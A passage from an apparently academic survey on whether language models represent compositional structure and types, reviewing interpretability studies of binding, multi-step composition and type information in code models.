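The final tests used different missing pairs, and arithmetic was again the only task where the result for GPT-OSS did not clearly exceed the baseline. There are so few numbers and positions that GPT-OSS could have a separate vector for each number in each position, but the fit may also have been too noisy. The result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

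Because the researchers withheld the pairs only from the fit, GPT-OSS's training data may have included all of them. Networks often fail on combinations that were absent from training. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Linzen in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may create systematic vectors only for the combinations it includes. For example, in a simple model that looks up one vector per word, the vector for "queen" may come close to king − man + woman, but only if "queen" occurred in the training text. Otherwise, the vector would have stayed at its random starting point.

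### What a good fit leaves open

In the 2026 experiments, McCoy and colleagues chose the roles, and a scheme can fit well even if it is more detailed than the network's own. For example, a bidirectional scheme can imitate a left-to-right one if it assigns the same vector to "2nd and 3rd from last" and "2nd and 4th from last". The best scheme for code had 3,771 roles, but GPT-OSS may distinguish far fewer. They could have tested this by simplifying the scheme until the fit got worse, but they did not try. They also cannot tell whether a network uses full tensor products or one of the compressed versions in vector symbolic architectures, because the formula covers both.

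The fillers and roles are also flat. The fit learns one vector for each whole position, even for an adjective in a phrase inside the subject. In Smolensky's encoding of nested expressions, the role for that position would be a product of simpler roles, one for each level. The fits don't test whether networks build roles this way or explain how a network computes its vectors, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks calculate tensor products.

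### Binding with matching tags

A different line of research looks at how models connect two pieces of information in a text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, use the example of a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in that of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to connect him with Thailand. They propose that it adds matching tags, called binding IDs, to the vectors of the words that belong together:

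```
Alice + e₁        France + a₁
Bob + e₂          Thailand + a₂
```

When asked about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his. The tags only number the person-country pairs and don't encode who the people are or which countries the text mentions.

To test this in LLaMA-30B, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two country tags by averaging over many texts. Adding this difference to France's vector and subtracting it from Thailand's should exchange their tags. They did the same for the names, and measured how often the model still gave the original answers:

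| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags destroyed the original connections, and swapping both sets restored them. Edits with random vectors had almost no effect. The researchers also swapped the position information of the two names, or of the two countries. The model's answers hardly changed, so it wasn't simply matching words by position.

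Adding tags works here because each word has its own vector. If all the words shared one vector, the sum would not show which tag belongs to which word. A model could therefore use addition to connect words at different tokens and something like tensor products to store several words in one vector.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model, and IDs from one task also worked in others. However, they found a question-answering task in which a model used a different mechanism.

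Later work also suggests that tags numbered by order are only part of the explanation. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. They found that retrieval by position works well for items near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models also use two other mechanisms that give sharper signals, which the researchers call lexical and reflexive. An experiment with only two pairs, like the one with Alice and Bob, has no middle, so it could easily fail to show this.

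McCoy and colleagues list *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) among several papers that identify mechanisms with aspects of symbolic processing. Such mechanisms could help explain how a network uses the structures that DISCOVER finds.

### Structure without types

Constituent surgery provides good evidence for separable parts and binding to roles (conditions 1 and 2), at least on the tasks tested. In the Python task, researchers could change either the function or the argument in a call without changing the other. These are the two parts of the term `f a` in the application rule.

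This is not yet evidence of types (condition 3), because no call in the same task can be ill typed. The task's functions reverse a list, sort it, repeat it, or add a letter at one end. Every function takes and returns a list, and every variable contains a list, so GPT-OSS could solve all these problems without checking whether an argument fits. The edits to sentences similarly replaced nouns with nouns, and Soulos and colleagues deliberately replaced words only with others of the same grammatical category.

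For general rules (condition 4), the results on the withheld pairs suggest that most of the networks encode familiar words and roles uniformly. This is evidence about storage, but a rule must also produce the content and category of the whole. Recursion (condition 5) requires that this result can serve as part of something larger. The Python problems don't test this, because none of them applies a function to another function's result.

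Constituent surgery could test for types with a small change to the Python task. Researchers could add a variable that contains a number and edit the call so that a list-reversing function receives it. If GPT-OSS then predicted a type error, including for combinations of functions and variables that were missing from the fit, this would suggest that it checks whether the argument has the right type.

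## Do language models compute a whole from its parts?

The tensor product fits show how a network could store a function and its argument, but not how it computes a result from them. To evaluate `inc (len s)`, a network might follow the structure of the expression, computing `len s` and then applying `inc` to the result, or it might have learned to go from `s` to the answer in one step. Both methods can give the same answers, so for tasks of the form g(f(x)), researchers look for the intermediate result f(x) in the network's layers.

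### Two ways to answer one question

A model might complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Here x is Dallas, f maps a city to its state, and g maps a state to its capital. A model that composes the two steps first computes f(x), which is Texas, and then applies g to get Austin.

1. Earlier layers retrieve Texas from Dallas and add it to the residual stream.
2. Later layers combine Texas with the request for a capital and add Austin.

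A model that answers directly has a stored association between Dallas, the word "capital" and Austin, perhaps because they often occur together in its training text. The two mechanisms should leave different traces:

| Test | Composition | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the middle layers | Texas appears before Austin | Austin appears without Texas |
| Replace Texas with California during the run | Sacramento | still Austin |
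| Teach the model only that a new city is in Texas | Austin | no answer |

The first test is the weakest, because a model might retrieve Texas whenever "Dallas" appears in the input, whether or not the task requires it. The mechanisms can also operate at the same time, since each adds its result to the same stream.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, seems to use both an intermediate step and a shortcut to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew an attribution graph for this question and found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, along with the shortcut. They then edited features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the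 "say a capital" features, the model named something that was not a capital. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from the same question about Oakland, changed the answer to Sacramento.

Replacement features that did not represent a US state needed a stronger edit to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit the circuit less naturally. This is weak evidence for a category that restricts combination (condition 3), but a typed function that takes only states would reject any other argument, however strong the edit.

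Lindsey and colleagues chose cases where their method had worked, and their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas example therefore shows that a model can compose two steps, but not how often it does.

### Eighteen two-step tasks

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked at how often each mechanism occurs. They built 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)), including these:

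| x | f(x) | g(f(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| bogus | authentic (antonym) | auténtico (Spanish) |
| Cape Fear | Martin Scorsese (director) | 1942 (birth year) |
| 922 | 1022 (add 100) | 2044 (double) |
| Mount Rainier National Park | United States (country) | Washington, D.C. (capital) |

Each prompt gave ten inputs with their answers, followed by a new input. It did not state the task.

Models often failed to combine steps that they could do separately. Depending on the task, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters got the combined result wrong on 20–100% of the inputs for which it got every step right. On four representative tasks, this compositionality gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion parameters, but it did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which could write out its reasoning first. Adding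 an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2" made the gap shrink faster with model size, so some of the failures probably came from not recognizing the task.

To detect the intermediate result, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and multiplies a middle layer's vector by the matrix that normally converts the final vector into scores for the next token. They then measured the reciprocal rank of the intermediate result, which is 1 if "authentic" has the highest score and 1/2 if it has the second highest. They took the highest value across all layers and all tokens of the question. They examined only inputs for which the 3-billion-parameter model got every step and the whole right, which left 12 tasks with enough examples.

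In 82% of these examples, the intermediate result either reached first or second place or never reached the top ten. Nearly every antonym example showed the English antonym before the Spanish word, while almost none of the film examples showed the director before the year. Examples of adding 100 and doubling the result were split more evenly between the two patterns. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether an intermediate result appeared (r² = 0.22), so the model could answer correctly with or without one.

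The geometry of the word vectors was a much better predictor. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one fixed vector that, added to the input's vector, leads to the answer's output vector. The better this fixed vector fitted a task, the weaker the trace of an intermediate result (r² = 0.65). Results were similar for other Llama and OLMo models. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that training turns some two-step relations into single units, and that models compose only where they have no such unit.

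This explanation is plausible, but the researchers judged the shift by how similar its result was to the correct answer's vector. If the vectors for all birth years are alike, the result could score well without being closest to the correct year. The correlation is also based on few tasks, and it fell to 0.30 with a different method of reading the layers.

A missing trace doesn't prove that the model skipped a step, because the logit lens finds only information in the format of the model's output. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore also patched the intermediate vector from one run into another. In one case, they took the vector from a run that translated one word's antonym into German and inserted it into a run that translated another word's antonym into Spanish. This made the Spanish translation of the first word's antonym more likely, as it should if the model composes. But it raised the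 probability of the German translation about as much, so the vector must also have contained either the German answer or a representation of translation into German. In tasks with a direct pattern, the effects were clearly different.

### Unspoken intermediate results

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a more sensitive tool, the Jacobian lens. The logit lens assumes that a concept keeps the same direction from layer to layer. The Jacobian lens corrects for changes of direction by measuring how small changes to a layer's vector affect the model's final vectors, at the current token and later ones, and averaging the effects over a thousand texts. This gives every word in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. To exchange two concepts, the researchers swap the vector's coordinates along the concepts'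 directions and leave the rest of the vector unchanged.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in its middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. On 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept for a random one of the same kind produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

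Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers themselves, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the swap worked without a second step, because the direction for "spider" already contained a little of the answer 8, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

The steps of longer chains also appear in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens applied to Opus 4.5 showed 21 reaching first place, then 42, then the answer, 49. Activation patching confirmed that these numbers mattered at the depths where the lens showed them. This is nesting without written steps, since each operation's result is the input to the next (condition 5), though it is only three operations deep.

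The intermediate concept affects the answer mainly through a small part of its representation. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a vector for each intermediate concept by averaging activations, as one might for a simple probe. Only about 10–15% of the vector's variance lay along the lens directions. Swapping this part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the rest. A probe could therefore detect a concept mainly from activations that contribute little to the model's reasoning.

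A general rule (condition 4) would let many functions use the same argument. To test this, the researchers replaced France with China in questions about the capital, the language and the continent, using the same edit each time. The answers changed to those for China. But across 16 functions of countries, months, animals and number words, such edits succeeded in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when the edits were twice as strong. Countries worked best and number words worst. The model may process small numbers differently, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

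Sonnet 4.5 does other tasks without using these representations. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage followed by a question or instruction, and replaced its representation of Spanish with that of French only at the tokens of the question or instruction. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active lens directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero and hardly affected simple classification. Accuracy on mathematical problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

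### When the second step is new

The Claude models may have seen many of these two-step questions, or similar ones, in training. To control for this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training data contained every fact on its own, but used only some of the facts in two-step questions. We can call these the practised facts. The network then had to answer new two-step questions:

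| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after long training |
|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | perfect |
| unpractised | practised | partial improvement |
| practised | unpractised | near chance |
| unpractised | unpractised | near chance |

The failures come from where the network stores its facts. For a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer, and the layers above the fifth only convert it into output. For a two-step question, the lower layers find the intermediate entity, so the upper layers have to supply the second fact, which they have learned to do only for practised facts. It is as if the network had a complete copy of g in the lower layers and an incomplete one in the upper layers.

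Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training the upper layers on the unpractised facts, one at a time and without any two-step questions, and accuracy improved substantially. They also built a looped network, which uses the same four layers twice, so that the result of the first pass goes back into the layers that store all the facts. This network succeeded on all four kinds of question. Writing out an intermediate step helps an ordinary language model in a similar way, because the written word passes through all the layers again.

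Looping does not always enable a transformer to combine two facts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested questions whose intermediate entity appeared in no two-step training example. This test is probably stricter than the one by Zhang and colleagues, who held back facts rather than entities. A standard transformer and a looped one answered almost none of the questions correctly. Zhang and Chen then designed three looped networks that pass the intermediate entity to the second loop as an ordinary word vector. Two of them were almost perfect when trained to predict only the answer. When the same two were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then declined, although they could still recall both facts.

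Larger models can also struggle when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on prompts containing three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. The models reached only about 50% accuracy, where guessing gives 33.3%, and 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage. But *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (2024) describes circuits in two models of about this size, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, that solve a logic problem in several steps without writing the steps out. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model can chain steps.

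### Subnetworks for subroutines

In a two-step question, g takes the result of f as its input. Other tasks combine two results that a network can compute independently. In *Break It Down*, an early study of such tasks, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks to find the odd one out among four images. Three images followed a rule, such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". A network could test for "inside" and "touching" separately, or compare each image with a stored template of the whole.

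1. The researchers trained a network on the full rule and then froze its weights.
2. They searched for a small set of weights that could test for "inside" on its own, with all other weights in the masked layers set to zero.
3. They checked whether this subnetwork failed when the odd image differed only in "touching".
4. They removed the subnetwork from the full network and checked which of the two tests survived.

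If the network used a template, removing the subnetwork should damage performance on both tests equally. In many cases, performance dropped mainly on the test the researchers had used to find the subnetwork and held up on the other. A small version of BERT gave similar results for sentences, where the two parts of the rule were whether the subject was singular and whether the verb was singular. Pretraining made the separation between the parts more reliable for language but not for images.

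But the separation was incomplete. Image networks that had learned a rule about number and touching seemed to test for touching in a small subnetwork and for number across a wider part of the network. Searching for a subnetwork is a form of training, so it might create a subroutine that the network never used. Lepori and colleagues checked for this by repeating the search on networks with random weights, and several of their results did not differ significantly from this baseline. The remaining results are evidence of separable parts (condition 1), but they don't show that a network can apply one function to the output of another, because the tests for number and touching don't use each other's results.

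### Adjectives and nouns

Combining an adjective with a noun is a more linguistic case, because the adjective determines what follows from the phrase. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared the answers and the representations of 12 models on three tasks:

| Task | Correct inference | Incorrect inference |
|---|---|---|
| AddOne | someone who set a new record set a record | an alleged thief is a thief |
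| PLANE | a red car is a red vehicle | a small elephant is a small animal |
| CompComb | a trenchcoat is a coat | a turncoat is a coat |

The models came from four families, each with a basic version, a version tuned to follow instructions, and a larger version. The accuracy of their answers varied widely. On AddOne, the basic LLaMA-2 model scored 78 and the tuned version 18. On CompComb, scores ranged from 45 to 96, and larger models often did worse. The models' internal representations were more consistent. Linear probes for AddOne and PLANE performed above chance in all the models, usually best in the middle layers. For CompComb, the vectors for words such as "coat" were closer to those for words such as "trenchcoat" than to those for words such as "turncoat" more often than chance would predict.

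Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional structure but don't consistently use it. Both claims call for caution. Five of the twelve PLANE scores are exactly 33.33, the score a model would get by giving the same answer to every question if half the correct answers were yes. The three highest AddOne scores are also identical. Some models may therefore have ignored the content of the questions. A probe, meanwhile, could do better than chance by learning that "alleged" usually blocks an inference, without using any combination of adjective and noun. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link between the representations and the answers.

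### Rules, shortcuts and condition 4

The evidence suggests that language models sometimes apply one function to the result of another and sometimes produce the answer without computing the intermediate result. This mixture is not by itself evidence against an internal language. People can recall "better late than never" as a single unit and still build new sentences from words. Similarly, a compiler may replace `inc 4` with 5 before the program runs, but the programming language still has functions and arguments.

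If composition failed whenever a network had neither a shortcut nor practice, that would be evidence against a general rule. The transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained comes close to this pattern, because it could use an unpractised fact as the first step but not as the second. A rule like the one Evans's first speaker has learned would work for both steps. The Claude models do better, since the same replacement for France works with several functions. Across all the functions tested, however, these edits failed more often than they succeeded.

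The successful edits also leave open whether the model has one rule or many. In the application rule, f can be any function. A model could instead have no general rule, but one circuit that finds capitals and another that finds languages, both reading the same vector for France. Researchers could test this by defining a new function in the prompt and checking whether the model applies it to an intermediate result that it has not written down.

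Condition 4 also requires the rule to derive the category of the whole from the categories of its parts. Two-step questions provide almost no evidence about this, because their functions always receive arguments of the right kind. In these experiments, only the edits with features that did not stand for a state gave a function an argument of the wrong kind. Programs are better for testing this, because a type checker can determine exactly which arguments a function accepts.

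## Do code models represent types and typing rules?

Code models, which are language models trained mainly on programs, are the most direct place to look for types. Researchers initially looked for syntax in these models instead. In 2022, Hernández López and colleagues recovered syntax trees from the activations of pretrained models. This was not evidence that the models represent types, because even an ill-typed expression like `inc s` has a normal syntax tree.

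### Type errors in generated code

Code models break typing rules far more often than syntax rules. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) had open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters write programs in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. On average, 94% of the compilation errors were failed type checks and 6% were syntax errors. These percentages don't measure how many programs failed to compile.

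In one program, CodeLlama, a model with 34 billion parameters, had to complete `parseInt(num`, where the variable `num` holds a number. It continued with `, 10)`, which passes a number to a function that expects a string. This is the same mistake as in `inc s`, with the two types swapped.

Mündler and colleagues prevent such errors by checking every token before the model adds it to the program. An ordinary type checker needs a complete program, whereas theirs has to decide whether an unfinished expression can still become one of the required type. For `num`, it searches for a chain of operations that leads from a number to a text:

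1. `num` is a number.
2. `num.toString` is a function that takes no arguments and returns a text.
3. `num.toString()` is therefore a text.

The checker rejected `, 10)` and allowed `.toString()`, which CodeLlama then chose. This method reduced compilation errors by more than half when the models wrote new programs or translated existing ones.

Any categories CodeLlama has do not reliably restrict what it combines (condition 3). The original error doesn't prove that it has no types, though, because a model could represent `num` as a number and fail to use that information.

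### A call with the function missing

Gorgone and Carcassi designed *TypeProbe* to find out what a model's activations contain at the moment when it has to choose a function. They generated 90,000 programs in three versions: Java, Python with type annotations, and Python without them. Each program defines two functions that take different types of argument, then calls one of them with part of its name missing. Here is a program in the same style, with `?` for the gap:

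```
Unannotated Python        Java

def f_a(x):               static int f_a(int x) {
    return x + 1              return x + 1; }
def f_b(s):               static int f_b(String s) {
    return len(s)             return s.length(); }
n = 42                    int n = 42;
y = f_?(n)                int y = f_?(n);
```

The two functions do the same things as `inc` and `len`. Only `f_a` can take `n`, since `n` is a number. The model is given an argument of type A and has to find the function that takes an A, which is the application rule with the function left blank.

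The researchers tested the 1.1-billion-parameter SantaCoder and the 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama. Both models can fill a gap using the text on either side of it. At the token where the model is about to fill the gap, linear probes predicted the correct function, the type of its argument, and the type of its result. The eight types were strings, Booleans, whole numbers, decimal numbers, and lists of each.

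Gorgone and Carcassi report selectivity, but their control task gives a random label to each occurrence of a token, so the control probe can't learn anything general and scores about as well as chance. Selectivity is therefore roughly accuracy minus chance, with a maximum of 87.5 for the eight types and 50 for the two functions. When they trained and tested the probes on the same version of the programs, they obtained these figures:

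| Target | Model | Java | Annotated Python | Unannotated Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument's type (maximum 87.5) | CodeLlama | 87 | 86 | 84 |
| | SantaCoder | 87 | 86 | 85 |
| Result's type (maximum 87.5) | CodeLlama | 91 | 83 | 44 |
| | SantaCoder | 83 | 79 | 40 |
| Choice of function (maximum 50) | CodeLlama | 50 | 47 | 12 |
| | SantaCoder | 47 | 43 | 4 |

The 91 is above the maximum, which is possible only if the control probe did worse than chance.

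### Guessing between two return types

Unannotated Python is the hardest version, because the model has to work out the types itself. Even so, the probes identified the argument's type about 97% of the time. The type is often easy to recognize where the variable is assigned, since a string has quotation marks and a list has brackets. The high accuracy shows that the models carry this information from the assignment to the call.

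For the result's type, CodeLlama's selectivity of 44 corresponds to an accuracy of about 56%, and SantaCoder's 40 to about 52%. Both are far above the 12.5% expected by chance. But suppose that a vector contains the return types of both functions and nothing about which function fits. A probe could then guess between the two types. It would be right half the time if they differ and always if they are the same. If every return type is equally common and the two are independent, they are the same in one program out of eight:

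```
7/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1 = 56.25%
```

Both functions in the researchers' published example return whole numbers, so the return types sometimes match. Guessing would therefore be right at least 50% of the time and perhaps about 56%, which is as good as the probes. The exact figure depends on how the researchers generated the programs. This calculation is not in the paper, which compares the probes with chance.

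The probes for the function itself were right about 62% of the time with CodeLlama and 54% with SantaCoder, where guessing gives 50%. The models themselves probably did little better. A model chooses between `a` and `b` by comparing two scores, which it computes by rescaling its final vector and multiplying it by a matrix. If the functions always have these names, a linear probe on the last layers should therefore find any choice the model makes reliably, and the researchers probed every layer.

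A model would still need some knowledge of types to guess between two return types. Without annotations, it has to infer from `return len(s)` that `f_b` returns an integer. The results for unannotated Python are therefore reasonable evidence that the models assign types to functions, but not that they work out which function applies and what the resulting type is.

### Types written next to the gap

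Scores are much higher for Java and annotated Python because the line with the gap states the result's type, as `int y` in Java and `y: int` in Python. A probe can succeed if the model merely copies the word `int` into the vector at the gap. Only unannotated Python requires the model to derive the result's type, and its scores are about half as high.

The choice of function is stronger evidence, because accuracy was between 93% and 100% in the two annotated versions even though the correct answer is not written anywhere. The model has to connect the type of `n` with the function that takes this type. In Java, however, the word `int` appears both in the declaration of `n` and in the parentheses after `f_a`, so the model could just look for a matching word. The declared type of `y` is another possible shortcut when the two functions have different return types.

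Matching words may be a reasonable substitute for a typing rule, because a type checker also compares declared types. The two would give different results where the types match but the words do not, such as when a programmer defines `Count` as another name for `int`, or passes `len(s)` directly instead of storing it in a variable with a declared type.

### Two languages and misleading names

Gorgone and Carcassi also tested each probe on versions of the programs it had not been trained on. The programs correspond to one another, but their names and values differ at random, and lists look quite different in Java and Python.

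| Training → test | Argument, CodeLlama | Argument, SantaCoder | Result, CodeLlama | Result, SantaCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java → unannotated Python | 73 | 64 | 4 | 15 |
| Unannotated Python → Java | 47 | 73 | 45 | 53 |

The probes for arguments transferred well, so the two languages share at least some of the directions that represent types. Similar notation may explain part of this, since whole numbers and strings are written the same way in both. But SantaCoder's vectors also separated most of the list types, whose notation differs between the languages.

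The probes trained on Java found almost nothing in unannotated Python, as we would expect if they had learned to recognize the declared type, which the Python programs don't have. The probes trained on unannotated Python worked at least as well on Java as on Python. Gorgone and Carcassi conclude that explicit type information aligns with a signal that the models also produce without annotations. That is plausible, though the signal could still be a mixture of the two return types.

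In another test, the researchers gave every variable and function a name that contained a wrong type, so that a number might be called `var_str`. These names wouldn't affect a compiler, but the probes lost accuracy. For arguments in unannotated Python, accuracy fell from about 97% to 74% with CodeLlama and from 98% to 89% with SantaCoder. In annotated Python, the probe for SantaCoder's choice of function fell from about 93% to 75%, even though the annotations were still correct.

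The models therefore use more than names, but names interfere with their representations. Many errors were confusions between whole and decimal numbers or between one type of list and another. In unannotated Python, the probes often recognized that a value was a list without identifying what it contained. The models might represent "list" and "number" as separate parts of a type, or brackets might just be easier to notice than the values inside them.

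Gorgone and Carcassi point out that they tested only basic types and lists, in two languages and two models. They also acknowledge that linear probes cannot show whether the models use the types when they generate code. *TypeProbe* also lacks a baseline from models with random weights.

### Steering type predictions

Lucchetti and Guha (2025) provide causal evidence in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*. They asked models to fill in missing type annotations in real Python and TypeScript programs. For example, the body of `def is_palindrome(s: ?)` calls `s.lower()`, so `s` must be a string.

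1. They collected programs for which a model predicted the correct type.
2. They edited each program without changing its types until the model made a mistake. They renamed variables or types, or removed other annotations. In one case, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict`, which is correct, to `Repository`.
3. They subtracted the model's vector for the edited program from its vector for the original, and averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs.
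4. They added this average, called a steering vector, to the model's activations on other edited programs.

The experiments covered five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each tested on 100 programs for which it had predicted the wrong type. No type was the correct answer more than four times, so a vector that favoured a common type could not do well. Steering in the later middle layers corrected 50–60% of the mistakes in TypeScript when the programs contained all kinds of edits, and up to 80% when only types had been renamed. Steering almost always worked better than adding two solved examples to the prompt. Vectors built from Python programs worked nearly as well on TypeScript as vectors built from TypeScript programs, and vice versa.

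The success rate depended heavily on the kind of edit. The 2024 version of the paper gives exact figures for StarCoderBase-1B, the smallest of the models, along with the results of adding a random vector:

| Edit | Python, steering | Python, random | TypeScript, steering | TypeScript, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Removed annotations | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
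| Renamed variables | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| All edits | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

For renamed variables, steering corrected hardly more mistakes than random noise did. The difference was larger in the 7-billion-parameter version, but steering still corrected only 20% of these mistakes in Python and 26% in TypeScript. Renaming is the most important edit for condition 3, because a category should not depend on a variable's name.

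Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, which unusual programs fail to activate. However, most of the models had seen the original files in training. A model might remember some annotations, and the steering vector might help it recognize a familiar file after the edits. Testing on different files doesn't rule this out if the model has seen those too.

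The experiment also doesn't show what the mechanism does. As the 2024 version notes, the steering vector is an average over many types, so it cannot represent any one of them. It seems to move the model towards the task of predicting types, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses any particular type to choose a function.

Steering also failed to make predictions more precise. Sometimes the model's original answer passed the type checker but was vaguer than the expected type, such as `dict` instead of `Config`, or `any`, which permits every value. Across 70 combinations of model, language and edit, steering worked less well where more of the original answers passed the type checker (r = −0.69).

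### What a program does when it runs

Types are only one part of a program's meaning. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) studies another part, the states a program passes through as it runs. Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Each program followed five examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the training text never included the states in between.

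After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of examples. Probes then predicted the robot's position and direction after each instruction, and whether it faced an obstacle. A linear probe scored 63.2 out of 100 for the three together, and a two-layer network scored 82.3.

Jin and Rinard tested whether the model had only kept a record of the instructions, which the probes had learned to carry out. They changed what the instructions mean, swapping left and right turns in one version and giving all five instructions new meanings in another, so that "turn right" made the robot move forward. They then calculated the robot's new states and trained new probes to predict them from the same activations. If the model had stored only a record, the new probes should have done as well as the original ones.

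| Probe | Original meanings | Turns exchanged | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The original meanings were easier to decode in every case, which counts against the idea that the model stores only a plain record of the commands. But the two-layer network lost only 1.7 points when the meanings of the two turns were swapped, so it may have worked out much of the robot's state itself. Some of the larger drops could also come from the final grids in the prompt, which help predict the robot's later states under the original meanings but are a poor guide when all the meanings change.

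The experiment bears on a dispute about whether a model can learn meaning from text alone. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such models learn only the form of a language. They conceded that programs paired with tests could supply meaning, but only to a learner designed to interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard answer that their model wasn't designed to do this and learned by predicting the next token. They also cite a proof by Merrill and colleagues that a learner cannot recover the meaning of some programs from text, but its assumptions don't apply to the Karel model.

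Even a complete success would be limited evidence for an internal type theory. Karel's five instructions take no arguments and can follow one another in any order, so no program in the experiment can be ill typed. Jin and Rinard also call their method an intervention, but they changed the probe's labels and not the model's activations, so we don't know whether the model uses the states to write its programs.

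### Newer models and richer types

SantaCoder and CodeLlama date from 2023, and newer models write much better code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) examined a more recent model, Qwen3-4B, on 444 programming tasks. A linear probe on the vector at the end of the prompt predicted whether the program the model was about to write would be correct. Given one success and one failure, the probe would rank the success higher about 88% of the time. Prompt length alone gave about 66%, and the probe still reached 84% after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length. But the probe may mainly detect how difficult a task is, and programs can fail for many reasons besides type errors.

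Larger type systems would also provide stricter tests. Many languages have subtypes. If cat is a subtype of animal, a function that accepts any animal also accepts a cat, but a function that requires a cat doesn't accept every animal. A model with a label for each type would have to learn which labels fit which others, and in which direction. Generic functions would add another test. A function that returns the first element of a list has the type List A → A for every type A, so a model would have to work out the return type from the argument instead of copying it from the function. Gorgone and Carcassi leave subtypes and C++ templates, which serve a similar purpose to generics, to future work.

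In proof assistants such as Lean, types can express mathematical propositions, and the type checker verifies whether a term proves one. A model that writes correct Lean proofs may not represent these types, because it can propose many terms and let the checker reject the ill-typed ones. CodeLlama similarly needed an external checker to avoid passing a number to `parseInt`.

### Grammatical categories as types

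Probes for parts of speech might seem to have found types in natural language long ago, since a linear probe on ELMo reached 97% accuracy. But a part of speech is too coarse. "Sleeps" and "chases" are both verbs, yet a typed grammar gives them different types:

```
sleeps : NP → S
chases : NP → (NP → S)
```

NP stands for noun phrase and S for sentence. "Sleeps" takes one noun phrase and "chases" takes two, so "the kitten sleeps the dog" is ungrammatical even though each word has an ordinary part of speech. A probe would have to recover how many arguments a word takes and what kinds they are.

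A word's category is also easier to predict from the word itself than a variable's type is from its name. "Sleeps" almost never has an object, so a network can store this fact with the word, whereas `x` can be a number in one program and a string in the next. Invented words would make the test fairer. After reading "the kitten blicked the dog", a model with typed categories should predict an object after "blicked" in new sentences, and swapping its category with that of "slept" should remove this prediction. The grammaticality probes described earlier test something closer to typing, but a sentence can be unacceptable for many reasons other than a missing or extra argument.

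### Categories and rules

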